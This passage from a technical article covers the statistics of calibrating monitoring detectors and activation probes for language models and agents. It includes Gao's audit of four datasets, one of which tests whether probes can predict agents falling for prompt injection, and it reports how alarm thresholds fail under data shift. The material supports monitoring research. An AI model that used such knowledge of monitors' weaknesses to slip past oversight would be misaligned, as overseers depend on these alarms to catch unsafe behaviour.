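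The developer can solve this by calibrating on whole tasks, taking the highest score from each harmless task and applying the rank rule to these maximum scores. A 5% limit per task then requires 59 independent tasks, however many steps each has. Schirmer and colleagues count alarms this way for each output a language model writes. If an agent retries a task and a reviewer has to deal with any alarm along the way, all the attempts count as one unit.

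### How much a few harmful cases can prove

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the detection rate. A detector with a true detection rate of θ catches all of ten independent harmful cases with probability θ¹⁰. This probability is 5% when θ is about 74%, so catching all ten gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 74%. The other bounds in the table come from the exact binomial calculation described earlier.

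| Harmful cases caught | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 30 of 30 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

A developer with three confirmed cases of misbehaviour can't rule out that the detector misses most such cases, even if it catches all three. A bound on the miss rate calculated from these cases is valid only if none of them was used to train the detector or choose the threshold.

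A developer can require both limits at once, as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does for models that control robots. The method applies exact binomial tests to the false alarms and missed failures at each candidate threshold, keeps the thresholds that pass both, and abstains if none do. To certify a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and a detection rate of at least 80%, each with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 59 harmless cases and 14 harmful ones, and at those minimums every case must be classified correctly.

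### Comparing two detectors at the same limit

Researchers often compare detectors by their detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%, but the threshold that gives each detector that rate has to be estimated. If the threshold is the second-highest of 100 harmless scores, so that exactly 1% of them exceed it, the true false-alarm rate is between 0.4% and 4.7% in 90% of cases. Detector A may therefore seem to catch more than B only because its threshold happened to be too low.

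The effect depends on how quickly detection rises as the threshold falls. Let D be the detection rate, n₊ the number of harmful test cases, and g the number of points by which detection rises for each extra point of false alarms. If the developer simply uses the threshold that a share a of the m calibration cases exceed, the variance of the measured detection rate is approximately

D(1 − D)/n₊ + g² a(1 − a)/m.

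The first term is the usual test noise, and the second comes from the threshold. For a detector like the one in the first row of the opening table, with an AUROC of 0.90, g is 3.8 at a 5% false-alarm rate and 13 at 1%. The threshold alone then adds these standard deviations to the detection rate:

| Harmless calibration cases | At 5% false alarms | At 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.9 points | 9.2 points |
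| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 4.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

Testing on 100 harmful cases adds about 5 points of error. Collecting more harmful cases reduces only that part of the error, so the plentiful harmless cases are useful here, unlike for estimating the AUROC. A comparison involves two thresholds, so if their errors are unrelated, the threshold part of the error in the difference is 1.4 times as large as with one threshold. In Tehabsim and colleagues' example, g was about 40, so an error of one point in the false-alarm rate could change the detection rate by 40 points.

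The developer can include this error in a confidence interval by resampling the calibration cases as well as the test cases and choosing both thresholds again each time. Tong and colleagues (2016) proposed a graph that shows, for each limit on the error in one class, upper and lower bounds on a classifier's performance on the other class. One classifier is clearly better only where its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. They applied this method to 498 tumour samples from patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, and limited the share of high-risk patients missed. A penalised logistic regression clearly beat naive Bayes at most limits, but neither it nor a random forest clearly beat the other across the whole range.

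The comparison is simpler if the developer is choosing between two finished alarm systems. Each system is a detector with a fixed threshold, so it is a trained classifier in the sense of version 1. McNemar's test can compare the two systems on the harmful cases and, separately, on the harmless ones. If one system catches more harmful cases but also raises more false alarms, the result doesn't show which detector has the better scores.

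### Gao's audit of four datasets

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests whether probes with a high AUROC also work as alarms. It compares detectors that read only the visible text, probes that read activations, and combinations of the two. It sets each threshold with the rank rule, for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence, then tests the threshold on separate data.

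The four datasets have different targets. Models Under Pressure contains McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. In LASR, the detector predicts whether a model will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent will fall for prompt injection, which means carrying out instructions that an attacker has hidden in data the agent reads. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether an agent using a web browser will fail its task. The table shows the results for the combined detectors.

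| Dataset | Independent harmless calibration cases | AUROC | Detection at the 5% limit | Detection at the 10% limit | Actual false alarms at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold | – |

#### The AgentDojo test

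Gao let the agent attempt each AgentDojo case ten times and treated the ten attempts as one unit. Of 1,190 planned runs, 1,165 finished, and in 602 of these the agent reached the point where the detector reads its activations. Those 602 runs came from only 82 independent cases. At least one attempt was safe in 75 cases and at least one was unsafe in 38, so 31 cases count in both groups.

The probe with the highest AUROC, 0.92, averaged the activations over the whole text given to the agent. At the threshold for the 5% limit, it caught none of the 38 positive cases, which puts its true detection rate below about 8% with 95% confidence. The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks, because the AUROC is for single runs while the detection rate is for whole cases. A high AUROC for runs doesn't guarantee good separation between the highest scores of safe and unsafe attempts.

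Gao's main probe used only the last token and had an AUROC of 0.80 for whole cases. The threshold was meant to keep false alarms to at most 10%, but the probe flagged 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%). It correctly flagged 20 of the 38 positive cases.

#### Three causes of failure

Gao separates three reasons why an alarm can fail, each of which needs a different remedy.

One problem is having too few calibration cases. ST-WebAgentBench had thousands of rows but only 23 independent harmless task templates for calibration. Even the 10% false-alarm limit requires 29, so Gao set no threshold. Too few cases probably also weakened the result on Models Under Pressure. With only 69, he had to use the highest score as the threshold for the 5% limit. The combined detector then raised false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless test cases, and a larger calibration set would have allowed a lower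 threshold.

If harmful cases score no higher than the most suspicious-looking harmless ones, the solution is a better detector, not more calibration cases. On LASR, Gao tried a looser threshold without the confidence margin, and the activation probe still caught only 75% of positive cases at the nominal 5% false-alarm rate. He had required 80% in advance, a target he describes as specific to the project. Schirmer and colleagues found the same limit when they monitored solutions to maths problems. With about 30% false alarms allowed, a model trained to check each step flagged more than 90% of wrong solutions, but a detector using the solving model's own word probabilities flagged only about half.

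The remaining cause is a difference between calibration data and later data. On AgentDojo, Gao used the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores as the threshold for the 10% limit. If the test cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms in 75 cases would have been about 0.0017. This calculation allows for error in the threshold but assumes that the cases are independent. Gao kept cases with the same user task together when splitting the data, so several test cases may share a task. If they do, 0.0017 overstates the evidence for a shift.

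Tehabsim and colleagues provide stronger evidence that such shifts occur. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Sampling error from 200 prompts could explain a rate only up to about 9%. Thresholds from equally small sets of real-user prompts gave lower false-alarm rates, so the size of the calibration set was not the cause. The detector scores prompts by comparing them with reference examples, some of which also came from Dolly, so the calibration prompts looked unusually harmless. Recalibrating on real-user prompts reduced the false-alarm rate to about 5%, but average detection on Llama-2 fell from 97% to 57%.

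#### How far the audit's conclusions reach

Probes were still useful on some datasets in the audit. Adding activations to the text-based detector raised detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR, but brought no improvement on AgentDojo. The 95% interval for the gain was 15 to 43 points on Models Under Pressure and 7.5 to 13.9 points on LASR. These intervals keep the thresholds fixed, so they describe the finished alarm systems. On LASR, the combined detector also raised about half as many false alarms as the text-based one. Some LASR test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8 points without them.

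Gao also used LASR to test whether a probe would do better if its training goal matched the false-alarm limit. He trained one to rank cases well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught more positive cases (81% instead of 78%) and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% limit caught fewer positive cases (57% instead of 72%). Gao had already seen the test results when he tried this, so he calls the experiment exploratory.

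Gao's study has a single author, and its datasets are not a random sample of uses, so it can't show how often probes fail as alarms. The AgentDojo test had 38 positive cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. Its results also depend heavily on treating ten attempts as one unit. When Gao counted only the first attempt, the text-based detector caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 for ten attempts. Tehabsim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about low false-alarm rates with other detectors. At a 1% false-alarm rate, no detector based on a model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, even though average AUROCs reached 0.96.

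### The steps in order

Gao's procedure fixes each choice before the developer sees the data that could influence it. With the bounds from this section added, the steps are:

1. Declare the unit on which an alarm costs something, such as a conversation or a task with all its retries. Also declare what counts as harmful, when the detector reads the score, the false-alarm limit, and the detection rate that would make the alarm worth using.
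2. Calculate the minimum number of independent harmless units, and collect more than that from traffic like the traffic the detector will monitor.
3. Divide the data by unit into training, calibration and test sets.
4. Train the detector and any rival on the training set, including all tuning, and then freeze them.
5. Take the highest score from each harmless calibration unit and apply the rank rule. If no rank meets the limit, abstain and collect more units, or start again with a looser limit and say so.
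6. Freeze the threshold and run the test set once, keeping failed runs in the record. Changing the threshold afterwards requires new test cases.
7. Report the counts of false alarms and detections per unit with exact intervals, overall and for each important group. On AgentDojo, the text-based detector's false-alarm rate at the 5% limit was 2.7% overall but 14% among tasks in the messaging program Slack.
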